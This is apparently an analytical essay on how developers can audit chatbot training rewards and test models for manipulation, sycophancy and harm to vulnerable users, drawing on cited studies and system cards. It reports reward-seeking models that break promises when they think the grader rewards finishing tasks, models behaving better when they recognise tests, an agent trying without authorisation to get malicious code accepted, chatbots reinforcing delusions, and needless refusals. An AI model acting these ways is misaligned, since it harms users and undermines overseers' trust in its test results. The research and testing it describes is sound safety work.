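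Suppose a user expects to lose 2 kg on a diet, and the chatbot has weak evidence pointing to 6 kg. If the evidence deserves half the weight, the honest estimate is 4 kg. A chatbot as good as advertised would have better evidence and give it more weight, so its answers would usually be further from what users expect. To pass for that chatbot, the weaker one would have to exaggerate and say perhaps 5 kg, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

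The result can change when users check answers. Checking hurts the weaker chatbot, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best to move some answers towards what the user already believes, perhaps to 3 kg, which fewer users will check. If users check every answer equally often, the company goes back to exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi prove that in their model no pattern of checking makes honesty the company's best strategy.

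Nobody has shown that a real chatbot became sycophantic this way, but the theory gives auditors a reason to be suspicious of signals that seem unrelated to flattery, such as trust ratings or the share of users who come back. Human raters who look up only the answers that surprise them could have a similar effect, because they would miss errors that match their own beliefs.

### Rewards for sales and votes

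Some training signals reward influence directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and instructed them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner.

In one run, simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred them, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. The sharpest rise was in social media posts, where the share of one model's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

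Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The exception was the other model's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even as the posts became more popular. Rewarding popularity therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, and most of the increases were small in absolute terms. But a company sending a million pitches would send about 3,200 more misleading ones at the sales model's new rate. El and Zou mostly counted falsehoods and inflammatory rhetoric, so they would probably have missed a guilt trip made of true statements.

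### Models that aim at the grader

An audit can establish what training rewards, but a model may not learn what its developer intended from those rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to work out what the grader will reward and then do it. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

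Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the effect of the grader's rewards from that of the developer's wishes by changing what a model believed about each. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. In some copies' documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the others', this was reversed. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader during training.

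Suppose the shop finds its sales signal, replaces it with a reward for honest advice and retests. A model like the late copy would do well on the retest as long as it believed the test rewarded honesty, but might go back to pressing customers if it stopped believing that. The experiments used programming tasks, not conversations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Even so, a clean audit is weaker evidence about a model that pays close attention to its graders.

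### Whether due care rules out some signals

Users' approval can be useful in training, though OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, which a later section examines, lends support to the argument that a careful developer should never train on it. Users know things that professional raters don't, such as whether an explanation made sense to them or whether the advice suited their situation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* adds that reactions from real users are plentiful, and that the "Love" button is easy to interpret and is correlated with long-term satisfaction. But the paper's measures of long-term satisfaction include whether people keep coming back, and a lonely user may come back to a chatbot that is bad for them.

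There is also evidence that preferences teach models something worthwhile. In all three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were less likely to challenge a user who was right. A developer that discarded preference data might get a chatbot that lectures people, and if Yang and colleagues are correct, the chatbot would keep much of its sycophancy. Due care seems to require improving the feedback more than removing it. A company could ask people a month later whether the advice had worked, and limit how much a small group of users can affect training.

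Sales, votes and minutes of conversation are harder to defend as rewards for individual replies. They count a purchase made out of guilt the same as one made for good reasons, so the company has to anticipate every kind of pressure and penalise it separately. A model trained on sales will guilt-trip every customer on whom it works. This makes the reward harder to justify than the commission shops pay human salespeople, which is the usual defence of it, because a salesman who guilt-trips parents does it to one customer at a time and may be ashamed of it. The shop would lose some sales by dropping the reward, but it can hardly count the profit on warranties bought out of guilt as part of the burden of taking care.

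An absolute ban on such signals would still go too far, because one of El and Zou's models became more truthful when rewarded for popularity. A presumption against them fits the evidence better. A company that wants to reward sales should first have to score matched pairs with the combined reward and show that pressure doesn't score higher than honest advice. The pairs should include customers who are frightened, grieving or short of money, since pressure is most likely to work on them.

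## Measuring how often a model manipulates and whether it works

A reward audit examines what training favours, but a developer also has to test how the finished model treats people. It needs to measure propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, as a guide to process harm. It also needs to measure efficacy, which is how far the model's influence changes what people believe or do, as a guide to outcome harm.

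A developer that measures only propensity (how often a model manipulates) or only efficacy (how often the manipulation works) can be badly misled. Suppose a shop is choosing between two versions of its warranty chatbot, each expected to have a million conversations a year. Version A would use guilt in 200,000 conversations and persuade one in 1,000 of those customers to buy a warranty, for 200 sales. Version B would use guilt in just 10,000 conversations but persuade one customer in ten, for 1,000 sales. The shop would prefer B if it measured only propensity, and A if it measured only efficacy. A chatbot that explains warranties well will also change people's minds, so high efficacy is not bad in itself.

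### The DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google released in November 2025. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms, and the researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

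- Told to manipulate: participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative techniques.
- Hidden goal only: the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- Cards: participants read a set of short information cards and did not talk to a model.

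The cards also favoured one side. The experiments therefore compare a slanted conversation with slanted reading, and not with neutral information.

Each participant rated their view from 0 to 100, read the cards or had at least five exchanges with the model, and then rated their view again. In one policy experiment, British participants considered whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. The researchers then gave them a chance to act, first by signing a petition and then by giving part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, participants split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented all the campaign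 groups, funds and supplements, but told participants this only at the end.

To measure propensity, the study used an LLM judge to check every reply in the policy experiments for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Flattery was not one of them, so the study did not measure sycophancy.

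### How the researchers checked the judge

The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples that two to five outside professors had labelled. It classified 94.8% of them correctly and found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were right. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two people labelled each reply. On this set, the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time.

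Experts also labelled a small number of the hard replies and agreed more with the judge than with the lay readers. This is weak evidence for the judge, though Akbulut and colleagues count it in the judge's favour. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and the lay readers. People do not agree enough on borderline replies to establish a right answer against which to check the judge. The judge can show that one model manipulates much more than another, but it probably cannot distinguish a rate of 3% from a rate of 4%.

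### What they found

The judge found cues in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. A rate of 8.8% per reply can mean a much higher rate per conversation. If cues occurred independently, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37%.

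The true figure is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in particular conversations.

The effects on participants varied a lot by topic. These percentages are calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
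| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards. The model told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other, but it did not change significantly more minds. The extra manipulation may still have helped, because only about 500 people in each group began on the opposite side. With so few, the real difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in favour of the less manipulative model to about 9 points in favour of the more manipulative one. The study would have needed roughly 1,600 such people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

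The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the favoured fund, 17% of those who read cards moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement. The share rose to 42% among those who talked to the model when it had a hidden goal, and to 49% when it was told to manipulate. Here the instruction to manipulate did make a significant difference. But the researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than cards did. Their efficacy measure counts a change of mind whether a good explanation or a scare caused it.

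One result on health went the other way. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured supplement or were neutral, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened the preferences of 50%, compared with 58% for the cards. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on other subjects, perhaps because of its safety training on medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from a focus group. A model can therefore appear harmless because the researchers compared it with something very persuasive.

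Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to spend their bonus on a policy or health choice, although their beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pool the people who read cards with those who talked to the model, so part of the difference may reflect how willing people in each country are to spend a bonus. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a test in the UK will predict results in India.

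The researchers also found that conversations changed more minds when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings, and fewer when it appealed to fear or guilt. Appeals to guilt may still work, since the model may have used them mostly when a person was already resisting. Only an experiment that added guilt at random could settle the matter. Still, the mixed results mean that a developer cannot use a count of cues to infer how many people they will persuade.

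### Why 8.8% is not the rate in ordinary use

The 8.8% comes from a model that was secretly trying to win people over on contested policies. Chatbots that people ask to explain a policy don't normally have that goal. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. The judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when it was told only to help the person decide.

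The 1.9% is closer to the rate in ordinary use but still not a measure of it. The simulated participants drew out more than twice as many cues as real people did in the other two conditions, all the conversations were about policy, and some of the judge's flags may have been false alarms.

But hidden goals are common in business. A shop that builds its chatbot on another company's model can add one with a single line of instructions, such as "promote the extended warranty". The 8.8% figure is therefore a useful warning to a developer that sells access to its model.

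Efficacy in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary life either. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also doubts that the advantage extends to the wider world. One likely reason is that researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation, while a voter can ignore a political message. That reason applies less to a chatbot that a person chooses to talk to every evening.

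### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Most tests of manipulation involve no human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products and posing as the user's friend. Three LLM judges found the behaviour in 48% of replies on average. The rate ranged from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it).

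Those models are now out of date, but a developer can easily run the prompts on a new one. The test examines only a model's first reply, so it misses pressure that builds up during a conversation. Because the prompts are deliberately provocative, the percentages do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues note that their six categories leave out "confirmshaming" (making people ashamed to decline an offer), which the warranty chatbot does to new parents. When judging favouritism towards a developer's products, the Gemini judge was more lenient with Google's models than the other two judges were, so a developer should not rely on its own model to grade itself.

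Simulated users allow longer tests. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 1,000 scenarios and then grade each four-turn conversation for 15 manipulative strategies. Capability alone did not explain high scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the four most manipulative models, but GPT-5.4, which is similarly capable, was not.

The same experiment's efficacy results are less believable. The simulated user's resistance fell as the manipulation score rose (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail had the strongest link of any strategy. Among DeepMind's human participants, however, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success. GPT-4o both played the user and graded the conversations, so the result may reflect how one model portrays manipulation. Yue and colleagues also averaged the scores by model and type of scenario before comparing them, which tends to inflate correlations.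 Simulated users are better suited to measuring propensity than efficacy.

The choice of simulated user matters even when measuring propensity. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a sensible way to choose one. Five experts rated how realistically six candidate models played the user in ten scenarios, without knowing which model was which. The researchers then used the same simulated user for every model they tested, so differences in scores are more likely to come from the models under test.

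Other tests measure whether a model will help someone persuade people for harmful ends. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models to argue for things such as joining an extremist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results are relevant to misuse, but a model that refuses to recruit extremists may still guilt-trip a customer. The test also doesn't measure whether the arguments would convince anyone.

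All these tests concern the person in the conversation or the audience a user has in mind. An agent working on its own can also manipulate bystanders. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A developer that tests only chat could not find this behaviour.

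### What companies report about their own models

AI companies publish their safety test results in system cards or model cards. Google has published the most detail on manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, and Google released some results from its experiments with human participants along with the model. It published the propensity results, which measure how often the model manipulates, only in March 2026, after it had introduced a more advanced model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

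OpenAI's system cards concentrate on a different part of the problem, emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI describes its emotional-reliance test as a check for replies that break its rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The test conversations are close to a worst case, because they are usually very long and OpenAI seeds them with bad replies from earlier models. The scores therefore measure how well a model handles difficult cases, but not how often it encourages dependence.

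*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for OpenAI's newest models, which OpenAI assessed for three kinds of dangerous ability: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Manipulation is not among them, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework in 2025. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens any measurement of propensity, because a model may behave better in a test it recognises.

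Anthropic tests mainly for misuse. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version with less safety training ran the campaign more effectively than Claude Opus 5 but slightly less effectively than Claude Mythos 5.1. The ordinary version of Opus 5.5 also handled conversations about influence operations less safely than Opus 5. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Anthropic's next models also has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

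Anthropic found that, in some circumstances, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow a business's instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is the finding most relevant to the warranty chatbot. A customer would need to know about it as much as about influence campaigns, because a shop is far more likely to want help making a sale than help spreading propaganda.

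### The ethical limit on experiments

Researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot ruin someone's savings to test whether it can, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. After the experiment, participants watched a video explaining what had really happened and had to pass a quiz on it. With simulated participants, the researchers could have the model behave more aggressively than they would have allowed with people.

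The study still deceived its participants about campaign groups and supplements that did not exist. This seems justifiable, because people would probably react differently if they knew a chatbot was trying to manipulate them. The stakes were also small, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards. But this debriefing may not fully undo the influence, since some effects of AI persuasion last for at least a month. A careful researcher would ask participants for their views again after the debriefing and follow up with anyone whose views had not returned to what they were before the study.

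Because of this caution, experiments cover only the mildest cases. Someone who risks £1 on an invented fund may be much more careful with a pension, or much more easily frightened about it. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google is still working out how to ethically test influence over deeply held personal beliefs.

A company has a fair excuse for leaving out tests that no ethics committee would approve, since a researcher who deliberately harms a participant does something worse than a company that releases a product in good faith. But the public lacks the small stakes, supervision and debriefing that protect participants in an experiment. If an experiment would be too dangerous even with these protections, the company has a reason to restrict the model in that area until it has other evidence that the model is safe.

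### The least a careful developer should do

Before a release, a careful developer would at least:

1. Run several thousand simulated conversations that resemble real uses of the product, with instructions only to help, with an ordinary business goal, and with instructions to manipulate. Some should be long, and the judge should look for flattery as well as pressure.
2. Have two people check a sample of the replies the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed.
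3. Run the same conversations on the previous model to see whether the new one is worse.
4. Run an experiment with people in the main subjects and countries of use, unless the last one still applies. One group should talk to a model with instructions to persuade honestly, so that the developer can separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of good arguments.

The first three steps are cheap. The fourth costs more, but bonuses of $3 each for 10,000 people come to $30,000. Even with participants' pay and staff time added, the total is small compared with the cost of building a leading model. King also says that Google is releasing the materials needed to repeat its experiments. A large developer would have difficulty arguing that the burden is unreasonable.

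The developer has to set its own limits for these tests, and should do so before seeing the results. If a model instructed only to help repeatedly uses guilt, fear or false urgency, and human readers confirm it, the developer should hold the release until it has fixed the problem. This applies even if nobody in the experiment changed their mind, because the pressure does users no good that could justify the process harm. Even a low rate can affect many replies. In a service that sends ten million a day, 1.9% is 190,000. The developer should stop a release over any pattern that testers can reproduce, though it need not do so for an isolated lapse.

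If the model manipulates only when it has a sales goal, the developer could release it for general use but keep it out of sales products. If a model told to manipulate changes many more minds about money, medicine or votes than one that argues honestly, the developer should delay the release until the model reliably refuses such instructions. A model's ability to persuade people with accurate arguments is not a reason to stop a release, though the developer might still need safeguards under DeepMind's risk threshold if someone could misuse that ability on a large scale.

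The developer should judge each result by the unfavourable end of its margin of error. In DeepMind's policy experiments, that would mean assuming that the instruction to manipulate changed up to 9 more minds in every 100, rather than assuming it made no difference. A developer that finds this too pessimistic can recruit more participants to narrow the margin.

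## Testing with vulnerable users

Google DeepMind recruited its participants through crowd-working platforms, which have few people in a psychiatric crisis and hardly any children. A model that does not harm these participants may still badly harm vulnerable users, whose age, illness, crisis, isolation or dependence makes them easier to influence or makes the influence more harmful to them.

### Who counts as vulnerable

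Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, sort vulnerability by its source. Some is inherent in having a body and needing other people, and varies with age and health. Some comes from a person's situation, such as losing a home in a flood, and may pass quickly or last for life. Some is "pathogenic", meaning that an abusive relationship, or even a policy intended to protect people, creates it or makes it worse. A developer should therefore expect that users' vulnerability may be lasting or temporary, and that its own product may create it.

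A test in which the simulated user announces a diagnosis would miss vulnerable users who don't mention their condition. A man in a manic episode, for example, is vulnerable for weeks, during which he is full of confidence and barely sleeps. He may feel better than he ever has, so he won't tell the chatbot that anything is wrong. Children are easier to plan for, because a ten-year-old is vulnerable for years and a company can ask users' ages.

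The widower who stopped phoning his daughter after two months of evening chats with a chatbot is a harder case. He isn't ill, and he can still fill in a tax return. He is vulnerable mainly to influence that touches his loss, such as the chatbot's promise that it will always be there. He was already grieving when the chats began, but using the chatbot has made him dependent on it, which is a new vulnerability.

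The definition covers all three people, but it could easily cover everyone. Rogers and colleagues warn that calling everybody vulnerable makes the word useless, and that labelling whole groups vulnerable leads others to treat them as incapable. A developer can largely avoid these problems by asking what a person is vulnerable to and writing a test for that situation.

### Why averages hide harm to small groups

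Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations involve vulnerable users, so a random sample of 10,000 contains about 200 of them. The current version gives a harmful reply in 1% of those 200 conversations and in 0.5% of the other 9,800, for a total of 2 + 49 = 51. An update lowers the rate for other users to 0.2% but raises it to 10% for vulnerable users. The total falls to about 40, so the overall rate improves even though vulnerable users receive harmful replies ten times as often.

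Finding no failures at all is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually exclude any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, which gives the "rule of three":

highest failure rate not excluded ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For the 200 vulnerable users in the sample, a clean result excludes only failure rates above 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%. A model that fails vulnerable users 1% of the time would still complete all 200 conversations without a failure about 13% of the time. If vulnerable users have a million conversations with that model each day, it fails 10,000 times a day. Had the developer used all 10,000 test conversations on vulnerable users, a clean result would have excluded rates above 0.03%, or 300 failures a day. That limit is fifty times lower, with the same total number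 of test conversations.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%. The developer also needs a separate count for each group, because a test of 10,000 conversations divided equally among ten groups can rule out only failure rates above 0.3% in each.

A chatbot's failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. They found three mentions of self-harm after which Ash did not offer crisis resources. That is 0.015% of all conversations, but 0.38% of those that an LLM judge had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm.

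### How developers can run the tests

A developer can't ethically try out an untested chatbot on people in psychosis, so most tests use simulated patients. Clinicians help write a persona, a description of a person's circumstances and state of mind. A language model plays that person, and an LLM judge grades the conversation.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. It uses 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. An automated judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and was honest about being an AI. The judge's ratings agree with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings agree with one another (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

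Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, which gives 180 conversations with users at some risk. Even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 1.7%, so a developer with many users should run far more conversations. VERA-MH also starts every conversation from scratch, so it would miss a dependence like the widower's.

To test how a chatbot treats vulnerable users, a developer has to run long conversations with its memory switched on. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that adding personal memories made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, most of all for a persona who had lost several people close to her and relied heavily on the chatbot.

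The developer should also test the product that people actually use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface for programmers, which can bypass the app's filters and instructions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the API with the ChatGPT app by adapting Spiral-Bench, a test in which a language model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns. They ran 56 conversations about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. When they repeated the API test two months later, the results had reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that a test from a few months ago still describes its product.

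Experts can also play the vulnerable user. A psychologist can change tactics mid-conversation and try things that weren't written into a persona. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, point out that such red-teaming is slow and hard to standardise, and that human testers may settle into stereotyped tactics.

Consulting affected people helps a developer decide what to count as harm. Belli and colleagues opened VERA-MH to public comment for 60 days and invited responses from people with lived experience as well as clinicians. The decision can depend on whom the developer asks. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents often saw a risk as soon as emotional dependence or self-harm came up, whereas experts considered how often and for how long it came up.

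### What recent tests have found

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test for teenagers. The researchers worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios for users aged 13 to 17, and ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. Any later difference between the copies was then more likely to come from the teenager's response than from the scenario.

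Every test was run twice, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed it in any copy of the scenario, so these are not failure rates per conversation.

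The prompt helped much more with some problems than others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though many of the improved replies were still only partly adequate. Failures to respond to indirect hints of suicide stayed at 52%, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%. Without the prompt, the failure rate on emotional dependence was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager turned down outside help than when they accepted it, compared with a gap of 1.6 points with the prompt.

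A few hundred conversations are enough to find failures this common. Developers need the larger samples once they have fixed these failures and want to claim that few remain.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations instead of simulating users. They used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of about 20 messages and had other models write a new reply for each. Chatbots in the original transcripts showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

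That comparison exaggerates the improvement. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again, its rate was only 50.3%, largely because they had picked the worst stretches. A developer using this method should rerun its old model alongside the new one. Moore and colleagues also found that adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is. Their method can't show where a better reply would have led, because the original transcript resumes after each one.

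Weilnhammer and colleagues studied which users are most at risk by simulating users with different conditions and aims. They combined five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour was most severe towards users with psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. There was much less of it towards psychologically healthy users who wanted the same things. The most dangerous replies were often supportive ones that fed a particular user's condition. For instance, enthusiasm about a business idea might help a depressed user but push a manic one towards ruin, so a developer can't test with a single generic "distressed user". The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so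 the results don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

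### How faithful simulated users are

Clinicians tend to find simulated patients convincing. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave the conversations an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) had 30 mental health professionals and trainees interview simulated patients, and the research team's own simulator scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. The team acknowledges that such ratings don't show that the simulation works the way a real patient's mind does.

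Simulated patients can each be believable and still be far too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores. The real people differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. On a standard depression questionnaire, real people with fairly severe scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, since one person may sleep badly but concentrate well, and another the reverse. The models gave that answer at most 4.5% of the time, so their patients had almost every symptom to some degree. People whom researchers had told to fake an injury for money came closer to real patients than nearly all the models did.

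Ten thousand conversations with what amounts to the same patient rule out much less than the 3 ÷ 10,000 figure above suggests. Developers should at least give the model a real person's symptoms to put into words, since doing so restored between half and two thirds of the variety missing from interviews.

Simulated users may also react differently from real ones. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, then had a GPT model write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

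The gap was widest when the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged to be wrong. Real users objected 12.2% of the time, while the simulated user objected 58.1% of the time, often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. In a test of delusion, a real person whose chatbot agrees that he has overturned physics will probably go on believing it, but this simulated user might reject the idea and make the chatbot look safe. Huang studied ordinary users, not people with delusions, and other simulators came closer to real behaviour. A developer should therefore check its simulator against real conversations before relying on it.

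Evidence from everyday tasks is mixed on whether simulated users can stand in for real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. Simulated users are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. If a chatbot praises a simulated user's plan to stop taking medication, it might well do the same for a real person who typed the same words. But a chatbot may pass every test because the simulated users were too sensible to expose its faults.

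### The objection from paternalism

A developer that tests for harm to vulnerable users may end up with a chatbot that treats every sad remark as an emergency. Some evidence supports this worry. Stamatis and colleagues also put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and to three GPT models. The GPT models always gave direct answers to questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, while Ash did so only about 5% of the time. The general chatbots would therefore have been more useful to someone researching a school essay.

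Needless caution can also do harm. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) feared that calling a crisis line unnecessarily could bring the police to the door. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person more alone. A safeguard like that creates what Rogers and colleagues call pathogenic vulnerability.

Developers also have good reason to test for needless caution. They can include healthy users and bereaved people who only want to talk about the person they lost in their tests, and count it as a failure if the chatbot keeps sending them to a helpline. VERA-MH rates how supportive a chatbot is, so one that only gives a phone number should lose marks.

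The objection applies more strongly to the choice of what counts as a failure. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots recorded before replying. Sometimes a chatbot noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a step such as suggesting counselling, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The judge failed 68% of those replies. That seems right for a 14-year-old who is harming herself, but an adult who has turned down counselling might reasonably expect the chatbot to drop the subject. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that current laws and frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do after such a refusal.

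Rogers and colleagues favour protection that supports a person's ability to run their own life. If a user doesn't want to call a helpline, for example, a chatbot could ask whom they would be willing to talk to, instead of repeating the number or giving up. Developers should test such replies with people who have been in that position, since clinicians and engineers may misjudge which ones feel respectful.

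### Products for minors and for companionship

Most users of a homework app for children or a companion app for lonely people may be vulnerable, not just 2% of them, so the Hand formula justifies much more testing. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have also made the danger easy to foresee.

A company whose product is for minors should use scenarios from clinicians who treat adolescents, and include simulated teenagers who argue, conceal things and refuse help. It should test the chatbot both with and without information about the user's age, because some children will lie about it. It should also have real teenagers check the simulated messages, which Mock and colleagues did not do. A prompt like theirs takes almost no effort to add, so a company would struggle to justify leaving it out. But even with such a prompt, a chatbot for children that misses half of all indirect hints of suicide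 is not ready for release.

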